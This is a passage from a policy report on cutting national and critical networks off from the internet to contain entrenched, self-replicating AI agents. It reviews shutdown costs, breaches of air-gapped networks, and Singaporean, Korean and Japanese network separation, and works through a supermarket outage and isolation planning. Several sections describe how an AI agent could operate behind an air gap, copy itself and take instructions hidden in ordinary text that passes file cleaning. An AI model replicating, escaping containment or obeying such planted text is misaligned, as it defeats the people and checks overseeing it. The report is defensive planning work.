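Isolating only critical networks would leave online shops, offices and social media connected to the internet, so most of the digital economy in the Brookings formula could carry on. The costs would fall on the isolated organisations and on customers who could no longer reach them online. These costs depend on which connections each hospital or utility loses, so none of the three methods can estimate them.

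The estimates also use an ordinary day as the baseline. If AI agents were entrenched in the internet, staying connected would have costs too, and a government should subtract those from the cost of a partition. There would be nothing to subtract if the warning were false, so taking the whole example country offline for three days would cost between $0.35 billion by Deloitte's method and $5.6 billion by the Brookings method with the British share. A rich country could afford the lower figure every few years, but at the higher one officials would be tempted to wait for better evidence.

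### Why the cost per day changes

In all three methods, the sixtieth day of disconnection costs the same as the first. West's estimate for a year without the internet in the United States, $2.8 trillion, is 52 times the estimate for a week.

People can postpone a purchase for a few days, but not for months. A study cited by Deloitte estimated losses of more than $65 million in the car parts sector from a 10-day internet outage at parts makers in the American Midwest, with the damage growing towards the end. Long outages also discourage investment, push firms towards more expensive suppliers and cause small firms to run out of cash. The Iranian online shop Kamva closed for good after months of disruption, so its sales won't return now that the country is back online.

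Adaptation, by contrast, reduces losses. Iranian companies moved their data, and the domestic messaging app Soroush Plus gained more than 9 million users in two months. Daily losses might therefore fall after the first weeks, as firms find substitutes, and rise again as savings and spare parts run out. Nobody seems to have measured this over a long shutdown. Multiplying a one-day estimate by 90 to plan for three months of isolation could give a badly wrong figure, and the closures make an underestimate more likely.

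### Losses without a price

GDP is a poor measure of medical harm. The Bell's *Moscow's not calling* reports that emergency medical staff had trouble transmitting information during the cuts. If an ambulance arrives late and the patient dies, the loss estimated by GDP-based formulas barely changes. A government that used these formulas to decide what to keep connected would give online shopping priority over ambulance dispatch.

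Some of the harm can even raise GDP. Iranians paid about $100 for a SIM card with restricted foreign access, and that spending adds to measured output. Advocacy Assembly's *Measuring the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* points out that the estimates also miss much of the informal economy. Someone who finds casual work through a messaging app may lose a week's income without the loss appearing in any statistics.

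People also lose information and contact with one another. An Iranian official named Sarafraz argued that prolonged isolation and unequal access had done Iranians more psychological harm than foreign content could have, according to *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access*. The January blackout helped hide a crackdown in which thousands of civilians died. During a partition against AI agents, people would need to know which services were safe and how to clean their own devices, so a government that cut off the public would have to send those instructions by radio, television or post.

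## The record of air-gapped and separated networks

If a network is permanently separated, its operators don't have to disconnect it in a rush during a crisis, and the burden of separation is spread over years. But intruders have repeatedly got into air-gapped military, nuclear and diplomatic systems, usually because somebody carried the malicious code in. Singapore, South Korea and Japan also separated ordinary office networks on a large scale, and all three later loosened their rules because staff found it hard to work under them.

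### How intruders crossed the gap

In 2008, a worm called agent.btz got into classified US military networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, said that someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to CHDS, a homeland security centre at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Until then, Lynn said, the department hadn't thought that anyone could penetrate its classified networks. The worm also reached JWICS, the top-secret network, according to emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*, a blog post about a newspaper investigation.

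The military's cleanup, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go effort, according to an article published by Brookings. StrategyPage's *The Worm That Won't Die* (2011), a weaker source, reported that the department still hadn't removed every copy after three years. Both accounts could be true if forgotten drives kept reinfecting machines. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, which some insiders doubted, but the worm got into the department's networks and stayed there regardless of who wrote it.

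NDTV reported that the Pentagon banned flash drives and later relaxed the ban. People still had to move files, and the soldier Chelsea Manning later used removable media to take entire classified databases out.

The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and infected removable drives probably carried the worm in. The security company Symantec traced its spread back to five organisations in Iran. Another security company, Kaspersky, later identified them as firms working mostly in industrial automation, so the plant's suppliers may have unknowingly brought the worm into the plant. It had been spreading for about a year when security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Iran has not published a reliable account of how long the cleanup took.

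ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes an espionage group that attacked air-gapped systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. The group also attacked a government organisation in an EU country several times between May 2022 and March 2024. As in earlier cases, the malware crossed the air gap on USB drives, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

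In 2016, intruders reached the South Korean military's internal network, which was supposed to be separate from the internet. Investigators found that the intruders had first compromised the military's antivirus supplier, and that a contractor had left a server connected to both the internal network and the internet.

Laboratory experiments have shown that infected computers can leak data across an air gap through sound, heat or stray radio signals. These intruders all crossed the gap without such techniques, through the routine work of staff and contractors who carried drives, installed updates and made repairs.

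These cases can't show how often air gaps fail, because networks that keep intruders out rarely make the news, and neither do undiscovered breaches. Most of the known attackers were also patient and well funded, or probably were. But the cases do show that a government can't assume a network is clean just because it has never been online.

### What an intruder can do without a live link

Malicious code behind an air gap can copy itself, collect files, damage equipment, or wait for a date or an event. But it can't get instructions from its operator when something unexpected happens, and the operator can't see what it has found unless it sends data back out.

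Removable drives can provide a slow link in both directions. GoldenJackal wanted to steal documents, so its tools had to get them back to an internet-connected computer. If an employee carries a drive across once a week, the operator may wait a week for the result of each command. Spies can tolerate that delay, but it would greatly slow an attacker trying to break into one machine after another.

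Stuxnet's developers planned its sabotage in advance. Symantec's investigators concluded that the worm carried everything it needed because the target computers probably couldn't reach the internet. It looked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and left other systems undamaged, so its developers must have known a great deal about the Iranian plant before they released it. If Iran had installed different equipment, the worm would probably have done nothing.

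Cutting a network's outside connection is most useful against intruders who are still exploring the network, and does little against those who already know their target and have left code that can act without further instructions.

### An AI agent behind the gap

An AI agent could do some of its exploring after it entered the network. It could read manuals and error logs, work out which machines matter, and try another approach when the first one failed. In earlier attacks, a human operator had to supply this judgement, either beforehand or over a communication link.

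The worm built by Guan and colleagues is the closest thing to a test, since it ran its model on GPUs it had captured inside an isolated network. But the researchers had provided those GPUs, and a water company's control network might contain none.

An agent would also have to bring its model with it. A compressed 30-billion-parameter model is about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick but is about 30,000 times the size of Stuxnet (roughly half a megabyte). A station that checks incoming drives could stop most such models by refusing very large files, although an agent might split its model into pieces or arrive on a contractor's laptop.

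Once inside, the model would not necessarily need a GPU. An office computer with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold it. An ordinary model of this kind has to read nearly all its weights from memory to produce each token, so a computer that reads 50 gigabytes a second would produce a little over 3 tokens a second, or nearly 290,000 a day. This is about eight times the output of Anthropic's 15 linked TV boxes. That rate would be too slow for a fast attack but probably enough for an intruder with months to spare.

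Such an agent would have limited skill, since models of this size still failed to replicate from end to end in Anthropic's tests. It would also make the computer run hot and respond slowly, which somebody in a control room might notice. A much more capable model would need a server with far more memory. The 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade experiment, for example, would not fit on any ordinary control-room computer.

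The danger therefore depends on the hardware on the isolated network. Old control equipment can hold little more than simple code that an agent leaves behind. Hospitals and banks are more likely to have powerful servers, and some are installing AI hardware on their internal networks. Before isolating such a network, operators would need a list of every machine that could run a capable model, and a way to switch those machines off.

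An agent cut off from the outside would still face some of the old limits. It couldn't download a better model or coordinate quickly with agents elsewhere, and it could look up only what it had brought along or found on the network. But isolated machines often miss security updates, so old information about their flaws might be enough to compromise them.

### Singapore takes its civil servants offline

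In June 2016, Singapore announced that about 100,000 computers used by public servants would lose internet access from May 2017 (Tham, 2016, *Singapore public servants' computers to have no Internet access next year*). Even banks and telecoms companies rarely take a measure this strict. The government spread the change over a year and let officials request a second device for browsing, according to GovInsider's *No, internet isn't blocked, says Singapore Government*. That device could not reach the government's email system or citizens' data.

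Singapore's "internet surfing separation" was much weaker than an air gap. It was meant to stop attackers from using the web to plant malicious code and take data out. Email stayed on the protected side, so messages presumably remained a way in. The head of the Cyber Security Agency said in Tenable's *Singapore Unplugs* that more than 16 attacks had got past the government's outer defences in the previous year.

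The Star (2016) reported that Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong called the measure "absolutely necessary" but admitted it would slow daily work. Rice Media's *What is Life at Work Without the Internet?* quotes a civil servant whose department had two internet terminals for 20 people. Staff had to keep getting up to download files, and some used their phones instead.

The clearest evidence that separation helped comes from Singapore's health service, which had delayed separating its networks from the internet. Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (2018) reported that health managers had chosen a remote browser instead because staff said they needed the internet every day, but technical problems delayed the browser until 2019. In June 2018, before it was ready, intruders stole the personal data of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a public healthcare group, and the prescription records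 of 160,000, including the prime minister. Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean said the government "could and should have" separated the hospitals too, according to The Online Citizen's *SingHealth fiasco* (2018).

According to a summary of the official inquiry on the law blog barnoldlaw (2019), technical staff escalated the attack to senior officials on 10 July, and investigators began trying to contain it that night. They saw more malicious activity on 19 July, cut off web browsing at SingHealth on 20 July, and detected nothing suspicious afterwards. The other two public healthcare groups had finished their own separation by 23 July, according to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Temporary Internet Surfacing Separation Implemented At All Public Healthcare Clusters* (2018).

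This is good evidence that a health service can cut off many office computers within days, and that doing so can help against an intruder who is already inside. The evidence that it helped isn't conclusive, because staff also reloaded servers from clean copies and disabled the tool that the intruders had used to enter, and some intruders may have remained undetected. The cut also came ten days after the escalation, when the intruders had already taken the patients' records.

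Patient care suffered after the separation. The Singapore Ministry of Health's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019) lists problems in emergency care, prescribing and appointment booking. Some hospitals without their own neurologists had used internet video calls to get specialist advice on suspected strokes, and the health service had to replace these with a dedicated line. Waiting times grew because staff had to look up insurance details and work permits on shared devices, according to a newspaper article reposted as wonderwomwen123's *Internet separation has lengthened waiting times for patients* (2018). James Yip, the ministry's chief data adviser, called the situation unsustainable and warned that the extra devices created new security risks.

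Hospitals worked this way for at least six months, but they could still reach the internet on other devices, and their suppliers and insurers were online. A partition against entrenched agents would also require removing those devices, or at least banning people from copying data from them.

Singapore then adopted a compromise, a "virtual browser" that opens web pages on a separate, closely monitored server and sends the user only a picture of them. The health ministry compared it to opening a letter in a decontamination room and giving the recipient a photograph. OpenGov Asia later reported that the browser had reached more than 75% of the health sector's 60,000 employees. Civil servants got a similar system. *Secure Internet Surfing*, from the government's technology agency, GovTech, now describes the original separation as a "last-resort measure" from a time when no mature alternative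 existed.

### South Korea gives up uniform separation

South Korea has had separation rules for longer. According to an opinion article in 이데일리, *AI 시대, 획일적 망분리에서 N2SF로의 신속한 전환이 필요한 이유* (2026), government bodies began separating all their work computers from the internet in 2006. Financial firms followed in 2013, after a cyberattack paralysed several banks and broadcasters.

Park (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, reports that the rules reduced the risk of hacking by limiting connections to the outside, but doesn't give a figure for the reduction. The rules didn't stop every attack. Between 30 September and 3 November 2026, regulators received reports of 40 security incidents at 37 financial companies, which exposed more than 473,000 records. Park doesn't say how the intruders got in. Banks have to keep websites and apps open to customers, so an attack on those could succeed without crossing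 the internal boundary.

Financial firms had complained for years that network separation kept them from using cloud software and AI. In August 2024, regulators published a plan to relax the separation rules, which Daum News' *Network separation rules for financial firms set for easing* describes as a major obstacle to new digital services. From 20 April 2026, firms could use cloud software on internal networks for office work, but not to handle personal identification or credit data, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026).

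A month later, the argument for easing the rules had changed from convenience to defence. Regulators feared that attackers would use advanced AI models to find flaws, and wanted banks to use such models to find them first. Under the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026), 49 large firms could get one-year exemptions for this purpose if they passed a security review. 도's *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대* (2026) reports that AI models in the first trial analysed millions of lines of code within hours. In September, regulators widened eligibility to 75 firms and planned to choose 15 of them.

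In November, the commission announced that it would fully replace the financial rules in stages, with a plan due by the end of March 2027. On 1 December, it confirmed that firms with strong security would go first (도, 2026, *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질*). The same package includes trials of AI agents that make financial transactions for customers.

A bank that can't use the best AI models may leave flaws open that an attacker with those models will find. The bank could reduce that risk without a permanent connection by running an open-weight model on its own servers, or by sending selected code out for analysis, while keeping payment systems separate. Hwang Suk-jin, a security professor at Dongguk University, recommended a similar approach to Park, with the degree of separation depending on each system's importance.

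The public sector is moving in that direction with a new framework that sorts information into classified, sensitive and open, and allows cloud and AI services for the open kind. According to 박 (2026), in *AI 활용 넓히고 보안은 강화…N2SF 전환 속도내야*, the aim is to redesign separation rather than abolish it. Agencies have no deadline for adopting the framework, and this year's trial budget was about 5.5 billion won, or roughly $4 million. 방 (2026), in *대규모 국가·공공 정보화 사업에 N2SF 적용한다*, reported that large government computing projects were still ignoring the framework a year after it took effect, so the intelligence service intervened.

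Giving up separate networks would make a future partition harder. A bank that still has two networks can cut the links between them in an emergency. Once its staff and software depend on outside services, it would have to rebuild that separation during the emergency.

### Japan's three layers

Japan separated its local governments' networks after a 2015 breach at the national pension service exposed about 1.25 million records. The interior ministry told the prefectures and some 1,700 municipalities to divide their computers into three layers. One held residents' identity records, another handled internal administration over a closed government network, and the last could reach the internet. Most local governments had made the change by mid-2017.

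The ministry later credited the layers with a large fall in security incidents, although municipalities tightened other defences at the same time, including shared monitoring of their internet connections. Staff had to clean files before moving them between layers, and found it hard to use cloud software or work from home. In 2020, the ministry began allowing municipalities to move more of their work computers to the internet-facing layer if they added other protections. It later also made approved cloud services easier to reach from the administrative layer.

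Two years is fast for so many separate organisations, but it would be far too slow after a warning about AI agents. Singapore's hospitals needed only days because they blocked one kind of access and left their internal systems largely unchanged.

### One-way links and transfer points

Singapore's order to its critical sectors after the SingHealth breach is typical in allowing exceptions to full separation. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told 11 sectors to remove all connections to unsecured outside networks (*Press Statement on the Government Lifting the Pause on New ICT Systems*, 2018). A sector with a strong reason to keep a connection had to use a one-way device such as a data diode, or a secured gateway if it needed traffic in both directions.

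A typical data diode is a fibre-optic link with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. No software setting can reverse it, so an agent that took over the computers at both ends still couldn't send anything backwards through it. The receiving computer can't request missing data, so the sender usually adds error-correcting information or repeats the transmission. Software on each side supplies the acknowledgements that ordinary programs need.

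The direction of a diode matters a great deal. Singapore's agency wanted diodes that let data in but not out, to prevent leaks, and an intelligence agency would want the same. A power station usually needs diodes that let data out but not in. If agents were already inside the station, they could send information through such a diode to agents elsewhere, but they couldn't receive a reply through it.

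A diode that only sends data out can't bring software updates in, so operators also need a controlled transfer point. Staff bring files to a separate machine, which scans them and may rebuild each one without any hidden program code. GovTech uses this kind of file cleaning for downloads. File cleaning would probably have stopped some of the cruder attacks, but it depends on everyone using the official route, and an engineer can bypass it with a memory stick.

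AI agents create another problem for file cleaning. The method removes program code and leaves the text, but an AI agent can take instructions from ordinary text. A maintenance report could therefore pass every check and still contain a message for an agent on the receiving network. Operators could reduce this risk by accepting only fixed formats, such as a list of numbers, but many documents people need to exchange would not fit them.

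## Hidden dependencies: measurements and large outages

A hospital may keep its patient records on a server in its basement and still lose access to them when it disconnects from the internet, because the server relies on a cloud company to check doctors' passwords. Such a dependency is easy to miss while the connection is working. An operator planning a partition has to find each dependency and work out how long the service would run without it. Losing some dependencies stops a service within seconds, while losing others stops it only after months.

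### How soon each dependency matters

Mobile service is among the first things to fail when an area loses its outside links. A mast can't connect calls or carry data without the operator's core network, the central computers that identify each subscriber and set up each connection. Janzen and Hollick (2025), in *Making Cellular Networks Crisis-Proof*, explain that a 5G operator can forward data locally, but only after the core has admitted the phone to the network. Most operators also run calls and texts from a few central sites. An ambulance crew could therefore lose contact with a hospital in the same town even though the mast and the hospital's servers were both working.

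In 2021, floods in Germany's Ahr Valley destroyed fibre under roads and bridges and disconnected large parts of the valley for days to weeks, according to *The User Perspective on Island-Ready 6G Communication* (2025). A national partition would avoid this problem if the operators' cores were inside the country. It would still disable any alarms, meters and other devices that use foreign SIM cards, because a phone company abroad has to approve their connections.

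People who log in through a cloud service can lose access within an hour or two of being cut off from it. The service gives each user's computer a token, a digital pass that expires. Microsoft's standard access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes. A nurse who logged in just before the disconnection might be able to use records stored in the building for about an hour, but colleagues starting their shift couldn't log in. A log-in server inside the boundary avoids this, provided it doesn't depend on the cloud to check log-ins.

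DNS failures would be spread over about a week. Stored answers to recent lookups last between a minute and two days, and then a name stops working if all its name servers are on the other side of the boundary. Names with servers inside the country would keep working longer, but lookups normally start from the root file. Root servers inside the country would have copies of this file, which expire seven days after the last contact with the source. Engineers could override the expiry, but they would have to know about it and reach the right machines in time.

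A certificate is a signed file that lets a program check that it has reached the right server. Certificates create a deadline because the organisation that issues them also publishes a list of those it has revoked, and a copy of the list is typically valid for about a week. Most web browsers carry on if they can't get a new list, but some systems that use smart cards for log-in lock everyone out.

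The certificates themselves last longer. Many websites use 90-day certificates and renew them a month before they expire, so each would have between 30 and 90 days left at the time of a partition. If the renewal dates were evenly spread, half would have expired by day 60 and all by day 90, which is also the length of isolation that Australia asks operators to plan for. The industry is shortening certificate lifetimes, to a maximum of 47 days from 2029, so certificates would expire sooner in a future partition. Operators can issue their own certificates, but only if they have already set up their machines to trust them.

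Losing a clock signal disrupts some systems much sooner than others. Windows office networks normally refuse log-ins from a computer whose clock is more than five minutes out, and a clock that drifts by a second a day would take 300 days to drift that far. The clocks at neighbouring 5G masts often have to agree to within about 1.5 microseconds, which the same clock would drift in 0.13 seconds. Masts have much better clocks and can usually take the time from satellites, so the masts at risk are those that receive it over a network link on the compromised side of the boundary.

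Licence checks are easy to overlook because they can fail long after a network is disconnected. Microsoft's desktop office programs block editing after 30 days without contacting the company. But some specialised programs check a licence server every few minutes and stop working soon after they lose contact with it.

Losing software updates and remote vendor support causes no harm until a machine breaks or somebody finds a security flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), the isolation guidance described earlier, notes that operators often keep the settings and built-in software for their control equipment in a document store on the office network. An engineer cut off from that network could have a spare controller and no way to make it work. The guidance recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, since disconnecting only one may leave some dependencies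 undiscovered.

### How much runs on outside providers

In 2020 Kashaf and colleagues studied how the 100,000 most popular websites used outside providers for DNS, certificate checks and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages on servers close to readers. They found that 89% of the sites depended on at least one provider for which they had no substitute. The top three providers of each service could affect 50% to 70% of the sites.

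The providers also depend on one another. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) examined the 500 most popular sites in each of 50 countries. On average, 17% of the organisations issuing the sites' certificates relied on an outside DNS company, and 26% relied on an outside content delivery network. A website's owner could easily check the site's own providers but miss the companies those providers rely on.

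A more recent study, *Municipalytics* (Holzbauer, Gegenhuber and Ullrich, 2026), traced where municipalities in 30 European countries host their websites, email and DNS. In the average country, 60% of municipal websites, 66% of DNS and 52% of email were on domestic servers. Weighting the municipalities by population raises these figures to 77%, 76% and 67%, because Germany, France, Italy and Poland host much more domestically than most small countries do. Microsoft handles email for 62% to 78% of municipalities in Sweden, Finland and Norway, and for up to 90% in Iceland.

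A server inside a country can still depend on a foreign company. In the Netherlands and Denmark, for example, most municipal email is on servers inside the EU, but American companies run much of it. Across the countries studied, the share located in Europe and the share under European control differ by up to 94 percentage points. Nobody seems to have measured how long a foreign company's local data centre would keep working without contact with headquarters.

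The same caution applies to central government. Northwestern University's *Analyzing the Challenge of Digital Sovereignty* (2025) describes a study of more than a million web resources from 61 countries, in which 87% of government web addresses were served from inside the country. But outside companies hosted 62% of them, and Cloudflare served 49 governments. Traffic to a domestic server can also leave the country on the way. In Albania, Latvia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, the Internet Society found that more than 10% of paths to domestically hosted government services passed through an exchange point in a third country. After a cut, BGP might reroute that traffic within the country if a domestic path exists.

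*Assessing Resilience in Authoritative DNS Infrastructure Supporting Government Services* (Septiadi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared 7,307 services in six countries and found that keeping DNS at home often meant having fewer backup servers. This was the pattern in France, Indonesia and Brazil, which kept more of their DNS at home or under state control than Australia and the United Kingdom, which relied heavily on foreign cloud companies. In Australia, all 37 government domains whose main name server was run by a state-owned organisation had just one such server. The countries best placed to survive a cut may therefore be the most exposed to a fire or a broken disk while they are isolated.

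These studies measure what outsiders can see, which is mostly websites, email and DNS. A power company's website could go down without affecting the grid, and a control room could depend on a cloud log-in that doesn't appear in any public record. The measurements are good evidence that outside dependencies are common, but they can't show how many essential services would stop.

### Large outages as accidental tests

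Outages show which services stop when a network fails. On 8 July 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, lost its mobile and fixed networks for about 26 hours, affecting more than 12 million customers. Staff upgrading the core network had removed a filter that limited the routing information reaching it, and the excess routes overwhelmed the core routers. Debit card payments failed across the country, even for people who were not Rogers customers, because Interac, which runs the national debit system, relied on Rogers for its connections.

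Many Rogers customers also couldn't make emergency calls. A phone that has lost its own network can normally call the emergency number through a rival's. But Rogers' masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to them and never tried another network. A partition could cause the same fault by separating masts from the core network. Operators would have to switch off the isolated masts, and they might not be able to do so remotely.

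On 19 July 2024, a faulty file in an automatic update to CrowdStrike's security software, which runs deep inside Windows, made computers crash each time they started. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many family doctors in England lost access to patient records and went back to paper prescriptions. Staff had to repair many computers by hand, and it took about ten days to get nearly all of them working again. Some organisations had stored the keys for unlocking encrypted disks on servers that had crashed too.

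A network that was already isolated would have escaped this failure, because the file could not have reached it. This favours disconnecting early, because agents might send out a malicious update in the same way if they took over a widely used supplier, as Madduluri suggested they could.

Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 began in northern Virginia. Two copies of an automated program got out of sync, and one deleted the addresses behind the name of an important Amazon database. The database was still running, but other programs couldn't find it. Amazon restored the addresses in about three hours, but the backlog and failures in other Amazon services that used the database lasted until about 15 hours after the outage began. In Britain, customers of several banks and users of the tax authority's website had trouble, although Amazon's London data centres were working. Some services that customers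 used from London depended on systems in Virginia.

The largest comparable case in 2026 was Microsoft's. Email and many other Microsoft 365 services failed for many customers from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultancy's summary of the official findings. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traced the failure to a hidden Windows defect that made overloaded servers stop responding. The servers were overloaded because maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved extra traffic onto the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. As servers failed, their traffic moved to other servers and overloaded those too. The Associated Press's *Microsoft updates effort to fully restore service after global outage* (2026) reported complaints from more than 70 countries.

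Essential services coped fairly well. In ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026), the city of Baltimore said its services were operating normally apart from delayed email, and a Toronto hospital network said patient care was unaffected. This suggests a hospital can manage for a day without email. But Microsoft's list of affected products included Defender, which is its security software, and Intune, which organisations use to manage their computers remotely. If agents attacked, defenders who relied on those products could lose them along with their email.

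Many people online blamed AI agents for this outage and others that week. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts found no sign of hacking. The week had the most problem reports in a year, nearly 6 million in the United States, but the number of major outages over the previous 30 days was below average. A government watching for entrenched agents would have to distinguish a cluster of ordinary outages from an attack, and might have only hours to do it.

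Hosting a service domestically or on a dedicated network didn't prevent failures either. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a damaged power cable disrupted one of Google's London data centres for about six hours in October 2026, and that banks, courts and hospitals had problems. A month later, a failure in the US aviation authority's own communications network grounded flights across the country. The authority said a flood of traffic had destabilised old equipment. A separate network for essential services could fail in the same way, and during a partition it would have no internet link to fall back on.

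Outside help stayed available during all these outages, which makes them an imperfect guide to a partition. Rogers' staff could use rival companies' SIM cards to reach one another. CrowdStrike published repair instructions online, and IT departments could read them on any device that still worked. A partition would remove many providers at once, and the engineers who understood a failed product might be on the other side of the boundary. But the affected organisations had no warning, so an operator that had prepared for months should do better.

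Most of the outages also ended within about a day, before any revocation list, licence or certificate would have caused a problem. Iran's domestic messaging apps began to falter only after two weeks. Later failures therefore have to be inferred from how the systems are built.

### A supermarket after a clean cut

Suppose a country disconnects all its foreign links at nine on a Monday morning and nothing else breaks, so the power stays on and domestic traffic still flows. Like Iceland, the country makes most of its shop payments through Visa and Mastercard, which process them abroad. Bloomberg's *Cyber Threats Spark Iceland Plan to Process Payments at Home* puts the two companies' share of Icelandic retail payments at more than 90%. Suppose the country has also adopted Sweden's new rules for offline payments. The timings below are estimates, since no country has run this test.

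At 9:01 a customer holds a phone to the terminal at a supermarket till. The terminal sends a request to the shop's payment company, which is in the same city. That company forwards it to the card network's computers abroad and gets no reply. The terminal times out after perhaps half a minute and declines the payment, although the customer, the shop and both their banks are in the same country and all their computers are working.

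The next customer inserts a plastic card and types a PIN. The card's chip checks the PIN, and if the bank has authorised offline use, the chip can approve the purchase by itself. The terminal stores the payment to send later. Sweden has had this arrangement since 1 July 2026, for interruptions of up to seven days, according to *Offline payments* from the Riksbank, the country's central bank. The arrangement covers food, medicine and fuel. Swedbank Pay's *Offline payments* notes that the requirement doesn't yet cover phones or contactless cards.

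By 9:30 there are queues. Some customers have brought only a phone, and others have forgotten their PIN. The Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* advises people to memorise their PIN, because they can't look it up in a banking app when the internet is down. Some older Icelandic cards also need a chip update to work offline. Customers whose cards won't work offline look for a cash machine, which may need the same foreign approval.

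The manager's log-in expires between 10:00 and 10:30. If the shop's ordering system runs in a foreign cloud, it has been unreachable since nine. If it runs on a domestic server but uses a foreign log-in service, it stops working now. The manager telephones the warehouse, which every other branch is also calling.

At noon the warehouse staff decide to repeat Friday's deliveries. This works well enough for milk and bread, but the shop is selling more tinned food and bottled water than usual, and they can't see how much is left. Drivers have their routes for today, but tomorrow's come from a planning program that may also be hosted abroad.

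When the shop closes on Monday evening, it has sold a day's food but received almost none of the money. If it takes $60,000 a day in card payments, its terminals will hold $420,000 of unsettled payments by the end of the seventh day. Some customers will have paid from empty accounts, so the banks and shops must agree beforehand who bears the loss. A card's chip can also limit offline spending, and a family doing a large shop every other day could reach the limit within the week.

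The seven days covered by the Swedish agreement run out on the following Monday. The government could extend the arrangement, but the chips and terminals would still have their limits, so the country would need a way to approve card payments domestically, which Iceland is already building. A country that started building one only after the cut would have to install it on systems that its card companies normally maintain from abroad.

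After about 30 days the first of the shop's 90-day certificates expire, and its office programs stop saving changes. By then its staff are probably ordering food by telephone and keeping accounts on paper. An expired certificate on the link between the terminals and the payment company would be more serious, because the terminals would not connect even to a new domestic system.

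## Plans and exercises for running essential services in isolation

The supermarket could fall back on telephone orders and paper accounts because it still had electricity. A power company has no such fallback, and most other services stop soon after the power does, so official planning for isolation has concentrated on power, water and similar plants. The closest thing to an official partition plan is CI Fortify, which Australia began in October 2025 and the United States adapted in May 2026. It is still mostly written advice. However, US agencies have field-tested one part of the problem, restarting a grid while intruders attack it.

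### What CI Fortify asks of operators

CI Fortify comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that runs the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Besides the three months of isolation described earlier, ASD asks operators to be able to rebuild their vital OT completely, in case they isolate too late or their ordinary backups are also compromised. To prepare for a rebuild, it tells them to keep tested copies of software and settings offline and to store spare equipment where crews can reach it quickly.

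The three-month figure is partly meant to make managers think harder. Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at ASD, said in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* that a company might go a week or two without its billing system and suffer little, but that three months would hurt. She didn't base the figure on how long it takes to remove an attacker, so we have no particular reason to expect entrenched agents to be gone by then.

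The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks operators to plan for "weeks to months" of isolation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, said the programme is about what to do when cybersecurity fails. TechInformed reports that CISA also asked suppliers to look for contract terms and server-based licences that could stop an operator from isolating a plant or practising isolation. CISA expects isolation and recovery planning to reduce the threat "within the next few years", which would be too late for the botnet that Amodei forecast for 2027.

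### From a list of pumps to a rehearsed cut

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and other partner agencies published a six-step procedure. A water company following it would first list the smallest set of pumps, controllers and computers that can keep water flowing. It would then name its critical customers, such as military bases, and set a target for supplying them, in litres a day. Next, it would group its machines by importance and exposure so that each group can have its own section of the network.

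The fourth step is to map every connection to the vital machines, including vendor log-ins, cloud services, radio and satellite links, and links to other utilities. For each one, staff record who owns it, what it carries and whom to call about it.

The company then builds physical points where staff can disconnect the vital network, and gives that network its own log-in server, DNS, clock and backups. This is probably the slowest and most expensive step, since it can mean buying separate switches and laying separate cable. Finally, the company writes and rehearses an isolation plan, and keeps a copy on paper.

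ASD recommends isolating in stages. In its example, a fictitious electricity transmission company first stops staff at home from reaching its OT, then stops remote access from its own offices. It then cuts every link between OT and other systems, followed by the less important links to other utilities' OT, and finally any remaining links. The early stages cause little disruption, so a company could take them on an uncertain warning and reverse them if it proved false.

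The company might move too slowly. Hutchison called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience". Agents that copy themselves in under an hour could get in while managers were still debating whether to cut the office links.

After the cut, staff have to check that it worked. ASD tells them to inspect the routing tables on both sides of the boundary, and to have monitoring software repeatedly try to reach one side from the other and raise an alarm if an attempt succeeds. The second check matters more, because routing tables can be misleading, as they were in Libya.

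### Who takes part and who pays

None of this is compulsory. ASD isn't a regulator, and Hutchison said that Australia's Department of Home Affairs would decide what, if anything, to make mandatory. The American version isn't binding either, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to come up in insurance disputes and lawsuits after an incident (*CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026). The firm sells advice to critical infrastructure operators, so it has a reason to stress this risk.

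Hutchison acknowledged that operators can expect extra costs, including for changes to how their systems are built. ASD published the advice partly so that operators could add the work to their existing multi-year investment plans.

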